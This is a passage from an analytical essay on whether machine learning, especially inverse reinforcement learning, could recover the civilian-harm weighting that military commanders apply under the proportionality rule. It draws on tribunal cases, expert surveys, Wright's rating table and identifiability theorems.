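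Some of that criticism fits poorly with a rule about expected harm. The damage an attack caused can be evidence of what its planners should have foreseen, but an attack can violate the rule without causing any damage. The criticism about military advantage is harder to dismiss. It came up again in 2017 in the Prlić case, about the shelling of East Mostar. Appeals judges found that the trial judges had called the harm excessive without determining the anticipated advantage. They still upheld the conviction for unlawful attacks on civilians because the shelling had been indiscriminate.

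Bartels (2022), in *From the battlefield to the courtroom (and back)*, describes Gotovina as the first case in which the tribunal really applied the rule. Its judges had previously set out the law without applying it to the facts. The appeals judges overturned the verdict without explaining how to apply the rule better, so Bartels concludes that the International Criminal Court has no case law to rely on.

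In 2010 Germany's federal prosecutor considered the Kunduz strike, which a German officer had ordered. The prosecutor took the view that dozens of expected civilian deaths would not have been out of proportion to destroying the fuel tankers and killing senior Taliban. This opinion comes closer than any of the tribunal's rulings to indicating how many expected civilian deaths would be proportionate. But it concerned a hypothetical forecast, and no court tested it.

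All this gives a designer perhaps six examples, half of them from officials who decided not to prosecute. Armed forces could provide more. The ICRC mentions a suggestion that they release their targeting decisions after some years, so that outsiders can review them and see more clearly what standards commanders apply.

### How far experts agree

If courts can't supply enough correct labels, experts might. De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020), in *Unreliable Protection*, tested how reliable experts' judgments would be. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, the participants were 289 academic experts in law and moral philosophy from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli military officers, and 960 US citizens. They read two wartime scenarios and answered questions about how much harm to civilians would be legitimate in each.

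The researchers examined whether the answers changed with facts that ought to matter, whether bias affected them, and whether the experts' answers were reasonably close to one another. The academics and officers responded properly to relevant facts, but the laypeople did not. Within each expert group, however, the answers were not reasonably close. Americans and non-Americans differed widely in both groups, and Israeli officers accepted fewer civilian deaths than American officers did.

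*Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* reports an experiment in which 331 lawyers and legal academics judged the proportionality of targeted killings. Their judgments, too, responded to facts that should matter. So experts seem to agree on which way a fact should move a decision but disagree about how far.

Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers behind *Unreliable Protection*, told the Israel Democracy Institute that nobody could name the coefficient that converts military value into a permitted number of civilian deaths. In the four-strike example, that coefficient is 1/k. The team had hoped experts would help find it, but the experts couldn't. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical follow-up, argues that the disagreement among experts casts serious doubt on their ability to give practical guidance.

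Political ideology may explain some of the disagreement. Petrova (2026), in *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war*, reports on six studies by Elad-Strenger, Statman and Kessler with thousands of people in Israel and the United States. In most of them, participants read about a country defending itself by striking an enemy headquarters in a populated area, then gave the largest number of unintended civilian deaths they would find morally acceptable. People on the right gave much higher numbers than people on the left, whether the enemy was real or invented. The gap also appeared in a study that took place as the war between Israel and Hamas broke out in late 2023.

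This result suggests that people bring different values to the question even when they read identical facts. It doesn't show that officers' legal judgments follow their politics, because the participants were ordinary citizens answering a moral question. In the last of the six studies, the researchers told participants either that their own political side largely accepted civilian casualties or that it strongly opposed them. This changed what participants thought their side believed, but not the number of casualties they would accept themselves.

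Surveys may overstate how much commanders disagree. Real commanders have staff, legal advisers and common training, all of which participants in the 2016 meeting named as ways to make judgments of excessiveness more objective. Officers in one headquarters probably do agree more than academics in 11 countries. But the American and Israeli officers in *Unreliable Protection* also had professional training, and their numbers still differed. A program trained on either army's decisions would learn that army's number, and agreement among the army's officers would not show that the number was legally correct.

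### Removing a commander's random errors

The strongest defence of the third premise is that, even though many labels are wrong, a program may not need correct ones if the errors are random. This is because a formula fitted to many decisions can be more accurate than the person who made them.

The psychologist Lewis Goldberg published the classic evidence in 1970. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists and trainees had judged from personality-test scores whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a simple weighted formula to each person's judgments, then compared both the formula and the person with the patients' actual diagnoses. The formulas usually did slightly better than the people they copied. In a 1979 review, the psychologist Robyn Dawes gave the average correlation with the diagnosis as 0.31 for the formulas and 0.28 for the people. The formula applies a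 psychologist's rule every time, even when tiredness or distraction would lead the psychologist to depart from it.

The same thing could happen with strikes. Suppose the correct k is 2, but a commander's k varies from day to day between 1.5 and 2.5, with all values equally likely. The commander should refuse a strike with an advantage of 5 and three expected deaths, but will approve it on about one day in six, when k falls below 1.67. A program that averages many of this commander's decisions estimates k at about 2 and refuses every time, so it improves on the commander without needing corrected labels.

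However, Goldberg could show that the formulas were better only because the patients had diagnoses. With strike records, a designer can show only that a program is more consistent than the commander. The argument also depends on the commanders' errors falling on both sides of the correct value. In another army, training and habit might lead commanders to use values of k spread evenly between 1 and 2, when the correct value is 2. A program that averages their decisions would use a k near 1.5. For the same strike, it would compare 5 with 1.5 × 3 and approve. About a third of the commanders, those with a k above 1.67, would have refused. The program removes the disagreement that would have stopped some of these strikes, while still setting k too low, as the commanders do.

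Many people seem more willing to endorse a strike that kills a bystander when they don't know who the bystander is. This is an error under Additional Protocol I, which requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. *What I don't know can hurt you*, by Danielson, Conway and Vonasch, reports five experiments with 2,204 participants about a pilot who can bomb a dangerous enemy target only by also killing a bystander. Few participants endorsed the bombing if the bystander was an innocent civilian, but more than twice as many did if nobody knew who the bystander was.

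If commanders have the same tendency, it would matter a great deal, because cameras often show people whom nobody can identify. Suppose again that the correct k is 2, and that every commander counts an unidentified person as half a civilian. With an advantage of 6 and four unidentified people near the target, they compare 6 with 2 × 2 = 4 and approve the strike. Counting all four people in full gives 2 × 4 = 8, which is more than 6, so the strike is unlawful. A program trained on a thousand such decisions would learn the same discount.

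Dawes also reported that formulas with random weights did about as well as those fitted to the psychologists' judgments, as long as each weight had the right sign. This helps with ranking patients by how likely they are to be psychotic, but much less with strikes, because a commander has to approve or refuse each one. Two programs can rank a hundred strikes in almost the same order, while one refuses ten of them and the other refuses fifty.

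Even the average isn't well defined when experts disagree this much, because it depends on what is averaged. For a target with an advantage of 6, one expert might accept up to two civilian deaths and another up to twelve, so their weightings per death are 3 and 0.5. Averaging the deaths gives a limit of seven. Averaging the weightings gives 1.75, which permits only three deaths, since 6 ÷ 1.75 is about 3.4. Neither limit matches either expert's view, and the first allows more than twice as many civilian deaths as the second.

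### Panels and split votes

An armed force could have panels of officers and lawyers relabel the old files instead of relying on the original commanders. Panel members can work without time pressure, and each can judge alone before hearing the others. They can also mark the refusals that rested on policy, if the file gives the reason.

If six of ten reviewers find a strike lawful and four find it excessive, a majority vote records it as lawful. A program given only that label can't distinguish this strike from one that all ten found lawful. The verdict may also depend on who sits on the panel. If 60 per cent of all qualified reviewers would call the strike lawful, a new panel of ten randomly chosen reviewers would reach the opposite majority about one time in six and tie about one time in five.

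Designers can avoid this by keeping the split as the label. In the toy model of approval, a strike with an advantage of 6 and two expected deaths has a 60 per cent chance of approval if k is about 2.8. A label that recorded only "approved" would push the estimate of k lower and lower, as approvals always do. The split is more informative and more accurate because it shows that the decision was close.

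But 60 per cent would measure the reviewers' opinions, not the probability that the strike was lawful. What the vote shows also depends on the question the panel is asked. If the question is "would you have approved?" and the vote is four to six, the majority label would be "refused", but the approval of four competent reviewers is some evidence that a reasonable commander could have approved. If the question is "could a reasonable commander have approved?", some of the six might change their answer. Even then, the vote can't settle whether the strike was lawful, because the four may all have made the same mistake about unidentified bystanders.

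The choice of reviewers also matters. *Unreliable Protection* gives reason to expect that a panel of American officers would accept more civilian deaths than a panel of Israeli officers. An armed force could mix nationalities and professions, but it would have to decide how many of each to include, which is another way of choosing k.

### Wright's table

Wright proposes to address the disagreement by giving commanders common reference points. The idea goes back to a training course in April 2007, where Wright asked a panel of an Israeli military planner, an ICRC legal adviser and an American commentator whether there was any consensus on the meaning of "excessive". Their answers ranged from damage that would "shock the conscience" to damage that was just "unreasonable".

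Under Wright's method, the commander first rates the expected harm and the anticipated advantage in good faith as marginal, moderate or substantial. The commander then compares the two ratings from the viewpoint of a reasonable commander. As an illustration, Wright suggests that up to one expected civilian casualty could count as marginal, two to four as moderate, and five or more as substantial. With those bands, the method comes to this:

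| Advantage | Marginal harm (0–1) | Moderate harm (2–4) | Substantial harm (5 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | not excessive | excessive | clearly excessive |
| Moderate | not excessive | not excessive | excessive |
| Substantial | not excessive | not excessive | disputed |

The last cell is disputed. According to the ICRC's commentary, extensive civilian losses are never acceptable, but a group of experts convened at Harvard thought that a large enough advantage could justify them. Wright would err on the side of protecting civilians. As a matter of policy, Wright would also rule out strikes in wars against insurgents when the two ratings are equal.

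A headquarters could use a table like this to sort its old strike files into the nine cells and send lawyers every approved strike that falls in a cell marked "excessive". Reviewers who disagree about a strike could also see whether they differ over the harm, the advantage or the table itself, which they can't see from a bare "approved".

The result also depends on where the harm bands are drawn. The garage strike, with five expected casualties, is in the highest band. If a month without rocket repairs is a moderate advantage, the strike is excessive, and if it is a substantial one, the strike is disputed. If the headquarters had started the top band at six casualties, the strike would pass in either case. The top band is also so wide that five expected casualties get the same rating as five hundred.

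Wright's own example has the same problem. In it, thirty-five enemy soldiers with a tank and four light armoured vehicles block an important bridge in a city. An air strike would probably kill or seriously wound between four and nine civilians in the block of flats beside it. Four is moderate harm and nine is substantial, so the answer may depend on which end of the estimate the commander uses. Wright acknowledges there is no easy answer.

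If armed forces agreed on the bands and the contents of the cells, a program could apply the table without learning any weighting from past approvals. The old files might still show how officers rate military advantage, for which Wright suggests no bands.

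## Inferring a commander's values from decisions

Even if a headquarters had complete files covering the right mix of cases, and every decision in them was correct, the proposal would still need its fourth premise, that a machine can recover the values behind those decisions. This is a question of identifiability, or whether even unlimited data could single out one explanation. Computer scientists have studied it since about 2000, mostly in robots and drivers, but the theorems apply to any decision-maker who fits the assumptions.

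### Verdicts and values

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward function and the machine searches for behaviour that earns a high reward. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward function from behaviour. A program that copies verdicts uses no reward function.

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey this work alongside a branch of economics with the same aim. They point out that inferring people's values, unlike copying their decisions, requires the analyst to assume that people choose, at least roughly, what serves their goals. With that assumption, the analyst can predict what people will do in conditions without a close precedent. Denmark, for example, has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and has rarely changed it much, so past sales data alone can't be used to predict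 what Danes would buy under a low tax. Economists estimated what Danish buyers want from a car, then simulated other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions.

An armed force that moves from a desert war to a city is in a similar position, so a commander's values would be more useful to it than a list of past decisions. The method can also work on a large scale. In the biggest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, Google Maps inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of its routes by 16 to 24 per cent. But a route planner can be useful without having found what drivers really care about, as long as its recommendations suit them, whereas a weapon that has to weigh lives in a new kind of war needs the commander's actual weighting.

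### The condition a reward has to meet

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which reward functions make an observed pattern of behaviour optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition like this:

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0, for every action a

The world is always in one of several states, and R lists the reward for arriving in each. The observed policy π gives the decision-maker's action in every state. The table P_π gives the probability of moving from each current state (row) to each possible next state (column) when the decision-maker follows π. P_a is the same table when the decision-maker takes action a instead. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At 0.9, a reward one step away is worth 90 per cent of the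 same reward now. I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1.

The expression (I − γP_π)⁻¹R adds up the discounted rewards that follow from each state under the observed policy. Multiplying it by P_π − P_a compares the futures that π leads to with those that a leads to. The condition therefore requires that the decision-maker could never have done better by departing from the observed behaviour.

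A single strike needs only three states: the proposal is awaiting the commander's decision, the strike has taken place, or the commander has refused it. Nothing happens after the decision, so each of the last two states repeats forever. Let the reward be A − kC in every step after a strike and 0 after a refusal, where A is the military advantage, C the expected deaths and k the weighting. With γ at 0.9, a reward that repeats forever adds up to ten times its size. If the commander approved, the condition requires 10(A − kC) ≥ 0, or A ≥ kC, which is the rule in the four-strike example.

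If every reward is zero, every future is worth nothing, so the left side of the condition is zero and meets the requirement of being at least zero. A commander who cares about nothing has no reason to prefer one decision to another, so this explanation fits any archive of approvals and refusals. In the strike formula, where the reward is wA − vC, this means that the weights on advantage (w) and deaths (v) are both zero.

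A designer can exclude this case by setting w to 1, but many rewards usually remain. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the one that best separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives. For the four strikes, that choice depends on how the designer measures separation. Each strike has a gap between the score of the commander's verdict and the score of the opposite verdict. Maximizing the smallest gap gives a k of about 2.14, while maximizing the total of the gaps gives 3, the top of the range that fits the decisions. For the undecided target with A = 5 and C = 2, a k of 2.14 leads to approval and a k of 3 leads to refusal.

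### What more cases can settle

Amin and Singh divide the ambiguity into two kinds. Representational ambiguity comes from how the reward is written down. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, doesn't change behaviour in any setting. For example, the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 express the same preferences as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. In the strike formula, doubling both w and v leaves their ratio k unchanged, so this rescaling isn't a problem. The all-zero reward is also a representational ambiguity, and more cases can never rule it out.

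Experimental ambiguity arises when two rewards would lead to different behaviour somewhere, but not in any case observed so far. A k of 2 and a k of 2.8 both fit the four strikes but lead to different decisions on the undecided target. Amin and Singh prove that a learner can remove this ambiguity by choosing the environments in which to watch the decision-maker, and that it needs surprisingly few of them. For strikes, the learner would choose proposals that each halve the range of possible k. A proposal with C = 2 and A = 4.8 tests whether k is above or below 2.4, and seven such proposals would narrow the range from 1.8–3 to a width of less than 0.01.

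However, nobody can arrange seven real strikes to measure a general's values. *Offline Inverse RL* criticises much of the theory for assuming that the learner can question the expert at will, when most applications have only a fixed set of data. A headquarters could present the missing cases to its commanders as invented scenarios, though all such substitutes lose some realism. The theorem also assumes that the commander decides optimally, using the same facts the learner sees.

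Records of whole operations introduce another ambiguity, which *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states as a theorem. No amount of data on behaviour in one environment can establish at which step of a plan the reward arrives. Suppose an army bombs a bridge and then takes the town behind it. Bombing the bridge has no value in itself and causes one expected death, so it scores −2 if k is 2. Taking the town scores 6. A different reward function gives 4 points more for bombing the bridge and 4 fewer for whatever the army does next, even if it halts, so the two steps score 2 and 2. Every complete plan has the same total under both functions, so the same plan is best under both.

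In the next war, the enemy replaces a bombed bridge within the hour, so bombing it brings no military gain. The first reward function scores bombing at −2, so the system leaves the bridge alone. The second still scores it at 2, so a system using that function would keep bombing bridges and killing people, even though it had reproduced the army's behaviour perfectly in the last war.

### A planner and a reward

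So far we have assumed that the commander always chooses what best serves the commander's values. But real people forget things, misjudge risks and follow habits. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what a machine could learn about someone's values without assuming how rational that person is.

The analysis treats behaviour as the result of two things, a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function contains what the person wants. The planner turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's reasoning, beliefs and biases. The observed policy π is the planner applied to the reward, or p(R) = π. The analysis then generously assumes that the machine already knows π completely. For strikes, this means that the machine can predict the commander's verdict on every possible proposal, so it would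 learn nothing from further records.

Even then, every reward function fits. The proof takes one line: for any R, there is a planner that ignores R and simply produces π. Here are four explanations of a commander who approves strikes when A is at least 2.4 times C:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Chooses the option that scores higher | A − 2.4C for a strike, 0 for a refusal |
| Chooses the option that scores lower | 2.4C − A for a strike, 0 for a refusal |
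| Follows a fixed rule for verdicts, whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
| Chooses the option that scores higher | 1 for the verdict this commander actually gives, 0 for the other |

The second row describes a commander who wants civilians dead and the enemy unharmed, and who always fails at both. The commander in the third row has no values, and the one in the fourth wants only to give the verdicts in the record.

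Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists do when several theories fit the same data, can't distinguish a commander's values from their exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can write out the planner and the reward. Running any of these pairs produces the policy, so a program for the pair needs only a few more lines to become a program for the policy. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself. The third and fourth rows are about as simple as that limit allows, because each consists of the policy and a few extra lines. The second row is the first with its signs reversed, so the two are almost equally simple.

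The proofs of these results apply to any programming language that can express the basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the explanation people would endorse is much more complex than the empty ones. They argue that such an explanation would have to state how strongly each bias affects each kind of decision, and that people disagree about what counts as a bias. If the conjecture is wrong, simplicity might exclude the third and fourth rows, but it would still not exclude the second.

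The machine therefore needs normative assumptions, which are claims about what people value or how rational they are. Nobody can derive these claims from watching people behave, but people make such assumptions constantly. A staff officer who has worked for a general for a month takes it for granted that the general isn't trying to kill civilians and failing. A designer can build the same knowledge into the software by having it assume that commanders want military advantage and prefer fewer civilian deaths. This excludes the last three rows and makes the theorem less threatening than it first appears. The remaining difficulty is choosing between pairs that a sensible staff officer would find equally believable.

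### Two commanders with the same record

Commander 1 trusts the casualty estimates in the files and has a k of 2.4. Commander 2 believes the staff always count too few people, silently doubles every estimate, and has a k of 1.2. For a strike with a logged estimate of C, Commander 1 requires an advantage of 2.4 × C. Commander 2 requires 1.2 × 2C, which is the same, so they have given the same verdict on every strike in the archive.

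The headquarters then starts counting people by live video, and both commanders trust the new figures. The next proposal has an advantage of 7 and an estimate of four deaths. Commander 1 needs an advantage of 9.6 and refuses, while Commander 2 needs only 4.8 and approves, a difference that even a million earlier decisions would not have revealed.

Neither commander is irrational. An officer who knew that the US worksheet of 2009 left out passers-by had good reason to expect more deaths than it showed. The archive reveals only the product of the commander's k and the factor by which the commander adjusts the casualty estimate. A k of 0.8 with a factor of 3 would produce the same record. So would a commander with a k of 1.2 who trusts the casualty figures but thinks intelligence officers overstate the value of their targets, and so halves every advantage score.

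A designer who assumes that commanders trust their files will estimate k at 2.4 in all these cases. For Commander 2, this mistake makes the software more cautious than the commander. For a third commander, who thinks the staff exaggerate, halves every estimate and has a k of 4.8, it makes the software less cautious. If a strike has an advantage of 7 and everyone accepts the estimate of two deaths, this commander requires an advantage of 9.6 and refuses, while the software requires only 4.8 and approves. The files don't show which of these mistakes the designer has made.

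In future, commanders could record on the approval form how many deaths they expect. Commander 2 would write eight where the staff had put four, making the difference in k visible. This would be easy to introduce, but some officers would just copy the staff's number, and armed forces' existing archives would still lack the commanders' own estimates.

### Wrong models of the decision-maker

Any program that infers values contains a model of how values lead to choices. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses how wrong this model can be before the inferred reward becomes unreliable. It examines the standard models in the field, one of which assumes that people always choose the best option. Another, called Boltzmann-rational, assumes that they choose better options more often but sometimes make mistakes. A third also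 allows for random variation but assumes that people deliberately vary their behaviour.

Unlike the model of perfect choice, which allows for no errors, the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates a wrong guess about how often people slip. Suppose a commander has a k of 2 and chooses twice as consistently as the program assumes. If the program can fit both weights freely, it will find 2 for advantage and 4 for deaths instead of 1 and 2, and the ratio will still be right. This protection covers only random slips, so a bias that pushes many decisions in the same direction will look like a preference.

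Inference fails under all of the standard models if the model is even slightly wrong about what the decision-maker believes will follow from an action. In the example of the two commanders, the designer's model predicts C deaths from a strike, while Commander 2 expects twice as many. A slightly wrong discount factor causes the same failure. Skalse and Abate also prove that a reward learned in one environment may not lead to good behaviour in another where actions have different consequences, even if the two are very similar. The example of the replaced bridge shows how this can happen.

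They find that the one exception is a choice between two actions in a single state, where the model of perfect choice reveals the person's complete ranking of the options. A single decision to approve or refuse a strike has this form, but the ranking it reveals is just the verdict, which was already in the file. Learning how much advantage a commander requires per death means comparing different strikes, and each one is a different state.

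These theorems concern what can be guaranteed for reward functions of any shape, and practical designs can be less fragile. If the reward must take the form A − kC, a commander who silently adds 10 per cent to every estimate makes k look only 10 per cent too high. This simple formula gives some stability, but it relies on a strong assumption about what commanders care about. Skalse and Abate also note that one of their other negative results, about small changes in observed behaviour, depends on rewards very close to zero, which real people are unlikely to have.

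The software is also unlikely to warn that its model is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a wrong model still yields a well-defined reward, which may not be the person's own. Given a large archive from Commander 2, a program that assumes the commander trusted the estimates would report a k of 2.4 with a narrow margin of error.

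### Options the commander did not have

A program can also be wrong about what else the commander could have done. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they noticed only its flashy packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger packet will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

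Something similar could happen when the commander approves a daytime strike that has an advantage of 6 and three expected deaths. The file shows that the base also stocked a smaller bomb with the same advantage and one expected death, but the only aircraft able to carry it had already left. The commander had to choose between three expected deaths and letting the target go, so the approval shows only that k is at most 2. If the program treats the smaller bomb as an available option, it infers that 6 − 3k is at least 6 − k, which is possible only if k is zero or negative. It then wrongly concludes that the commander doesn't mind civilian deaths, or even prefers them. The program would make the same mistake if it assumed that the commander could have waited until night, even though the launcher was about to drive away.

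Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in simulations where a robot watched a person cross a grid with patches of lava and inferred how much the person disliked lava and delay. They sorted the ways the robot's assumed options could differ from the person's real options into five classes. Some differences were harmless on average. When both sets of options included the best route and one set also had extra routes, the losses in some runs balanced the gains in others.

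The worst results came when only the robot's list included the best route and the person's list included an option the robot's lacked. The average loss was then 2.06 points, compared with 0.23 when the robot's list included everything the person could do. In the worst cases, the person chose what was the poorest option on the robot's list, so the robot inferred the opposite of the person's true values. The simulations drew most of the lists at random, so they show that the danger exists but not how often it would occur in practice.

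Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err towards a long list of options. This helps with strikes, because the list should always include refusal, but it would not have helped with the smaller bomb, which was wrongly listed. The file would have to show which aircraft, weapons and hours were available at the moment of decision. Leaving out a real option also causes errors. If the commander was free to wait and did, a program whose list omits waiting will count the delay as a refusal and set k too high.

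### Conditions under which values can be recovered

There are also useful positive results. Observing people in different conditions can separate explanations that a single environment can't. If both commanders moved from a campaign with rough estimates to one with reliable video, the advantage Commander 2 requires per logged death would fall from 2.4 to 1.2, while Commander 1's would stay at 2.4.

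*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an exact test for when this works with two experts. The analyst combines the tables of probabilities from both environments into one matrix and calculates its rank, which is the number of independent constraints it contains. The reward can be recovered, up to a constant, if and only if the rank is one less than twice the number of states. Recovering the reward is easier if it is a weighted sum of a few chosen features, as A − kC is.

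The result holds only if the experts share the same reward, each acts optimally apart from some random variation, and the analyst knows or can estimate what each action leads to in each environment. Strike records might meet the first condition if one officer served in both campaigns and kept the same k. They probably don't meet it across armies, because surveys have found that Israeli and American officers accept different numbers of civilian deaths. Tired officers under pressure may not meet the second condition. The third condition brings back the original problem, because the analyst would have to know that Commander 2 trusted the video but not the worksheet.

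Rolland and colleagues also prove that no number of experts is enough to infer their values fully if part of the environment, such as the weather, changes regardless of what anyone does. Commanders can't influence the weather, so their decisions don't show how much they value a clear sky. This gap seems harmless for strike decisions, because a program doesn't need the value of something that no decision can change.

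Enemies are a more serious complication than weather because they adapt. If a commander never strikes near schools, the enemy may move its launchers there. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) finds that a single fixed pair of strategies is generally not enough to recover the exact reward of a player who responds to another player's strategy. It therefore aims only for a reward that roughly preserves how the players behave towards each other.

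Disagreement between experts of different skill can also reveal their values. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) considers one optimal expert and others who fall short by no more than a known amount. Suppose the best commander in an army refuses a strike with an advantage of 4 and two expected deaths. This shows that k, the weight on each death, is above 2, but sets no upper limit. A less skilled colleague approves the same strike. If the colleague's errors never lose more than one point, then 2k − 4 is at most 1, so k is at most 2.5.

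Inferring values from several experts works best when the weaker experts behave differently from the best one but are nearly as good. To apply this to strikes, someone would first have to identify the best commander and measure how far the others fall short. That requires a standard for correct decisions, which neither the courts nor panels of experts have been able to supply.

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) shows that people reveal more about their values when they are unsure of the facts. Its main example is an emergency room doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. If tests were always certain, every sensible doctor would make the same decisions, and nobody could tell how they weigh missing a heart attack against treating a patient unnecessarily. When tests are uncertain, each doctor treats only if the probability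 of a heart attack is above some threshold. A doctor whose threshold is 20 per cent regards a missed heart attack as four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

The number of decisions needed to find the threshold depends on how many cases fall near it. If the probabilities in the files are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, 74 decisions are enough to locate it within five percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. If only a tenth as many cases fall near the threshold, the number rises to 738. The method can work even with some kinds of poor decision-making. For example, the decisions of a doctor who ignores every test except blood pressure and heart rate may still reveal the correct threshold. But assuming only that a doctor is close to optimal, without specifying in what way, is not enough to find the threshold, even with unlimited data.

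This result fits the task of identifying targets well, because whether a building is a weapons store is a matter of fact. An archive might therefore show how certain a commander wants to be before approving an attack on one. A threshold of 80 per cent would mean that the commander considers bombing a civilian building four times as bad as sparing a weapons store. The result fits proportionality much less well, because the method needs a correct answer for each case, and proportionality judgments have no correct answer to check against.

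Even for weapons stores, strike records only partly meet the conditions. The analyst has to know how the evidence in the files relates to the truth, and Laidlaw and Russell admit that this condition is "rarely satisfied in practice". Statisticians can often estimate this relationship from samples, but a headquarters seldom learns what was inside a building it decided not to bomb. The analyst also needs enough close calls in the archive, but staff who replan difficult strikes remove some of them before the commander decides. Finally, the commander has to judge probabilities as the analyst does. If one commander privately discounts the intelligence and another accepts it, they can have different thresholds and identical records, as the first two commanders did.

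### Copying verdicts instead

If values are this hard to recover, a designer might copy only the decisions. This approach has good support in familiar conditions. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a program can perform nearly as well as an expert, by the expert's own standards, even if it never finds the expert's reward function. For Commanders 1 and 2, a program that approves strikes when A is at least 2.4 times the logged estimate would have matched every past verdict of both, without any theory about what either of them believed.

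Whether the ambiguity matters therefore depends on how the inferred values will be used. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) makes this precise by comparing the ambiguity left by a data source with the amount an application can tolerate. A headquarters can tolerate a great deal of ambiguity if it wants to forecast its commanders' verdicts with the same staff and estimates as before.

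When the video arrives, the copying program still requires 2.4 points of advantage per death. It refuses the strike with an advantage of 7 and four expected deaths, as Commander 1 would, although Commander 2 would approve it. The program in effect treats estimates from the video and the worksheet as equivalent. Nobody chose that assumption, and it would be harder to notice in a neural network than in a formula with a visible k. A designer trying to infer values would at least have had to write down what the commanders believed about the estimates.

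Copying also offers little guidance in cases unlike any in the archive. A program trained on strikes against garages and radio masts will give a verdict on a dam, but the verdict will depend on which features of the dam happen to resemble a garage. Inferring values doesn't automatically solve this. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that an expert's behaviour doesn't determine the reward in situations the expert never reaches. If no commander in the files ever faced a decision that could flood a valley, a reward function can give any score to flooding one and still fit every file. A formula such as A − kC gives an answer for the dam, but only because the designer assumed that every death counts equally.

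To choose reasonably among the rewards that fit, Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, propose planning with an average of them. The first two commanders' k values, 2.4 and 1.2, average 1.8. Four deaths then require an advantage of 7.2, so the strike with 7 narrowly fails. But a designer could just as well average the deaths each commander accepts per point of advantage. These are about 0.42 and 0.83, which average 0.625, or a k of 1.6. Four deaths then require an advantage of only 6.4, so the strike passes.

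A more cautious system would keep all the plausible explanations and compare the decisions they lead to. It would approve or refuse a strike on its own only when those decisions matched. They differ for the strike with an advantage of 7, so the system would pass that one to a human. This would be a sensible use of inverse reinforcement learning, and it would show a commander which belief or value the decision depends on. But people who know the commanders would have to list the plausible explanations. If nobody included the possibility that an officer doubles the estimates, the system would find no disagreement and refuse the strike without passing it to a human.

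## What happens when practice or the law changes

Suppose a headquarters weighed civilian deaths correctly and a program has learned its weighting exactly. The proposal's fifth premise is that this weighting will still be right when the program uses it, perhaps years later and in another war. By then the armed force may have a new policy, lawyers may interpret the rule differently, or the war may be of another kind. Some of these changes make the program wrong without changing k, the military advantage required for each expected death.

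### Casualty cutoffs from 2003 to 2026

Policy changes are the easiest to document because the press sometimes reports casualty cutoffs, the numbers of expected casualties above which a strike needs higher approval. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, commanders needed special clearance to risk thirty or more civilian lives. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Tackling Tough Choices* (2016) describes how the US military gave increasing priority to limiting civilian harm in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and 2014. In a March opinion piece, McDonell (2017) wrote that the cutoff for Afghanistan was zero because American officials saw civilian deaths there as a liability in their relations with the Afghan government.

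During the campaign against ISIS, the cutoff changed over time and varied by place. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* cites an official report on a strike in Hatra, Iraq, during the first 15 months of bombing, which gave the threshold as "NCV = 0". Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) described a greater tolerance for civilian deaths as the strategy shifted to retaking Ramadi and putting pressure on Raqqa. Yet Adams (2017) wrote that the cutoff against ISIS could be as low as zero. Both accounts may be right, since Defense Daily reports that the process was meant to account for urban density, the value of the target and the surrounding buildings. In 2018 the Pentagon removed numerical cutoffs from its doctrine, a change few people noticed.

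No replacement figure seems to be public for US strikes in 2025 or 2026, including the air campaign against Iran that began on February 28, 2026. An outsider therefore can't tell what policy the files from that campaign would reflect. According to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), US forces reportedly used an AI-enabled system in the campaign to identify priority targets and help select munitions.

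Dorsey cites a December 2024 New York Times investigation, which reported that Israel loosened its rules for bombing Hamas fighters after October 2023 and killed many more civilians as a result. If that is right, a program trained on earlier Israeli files would have predicted the new decisions badly, and one trained on the later files would have learned a standard whose lawfulness is disputed.

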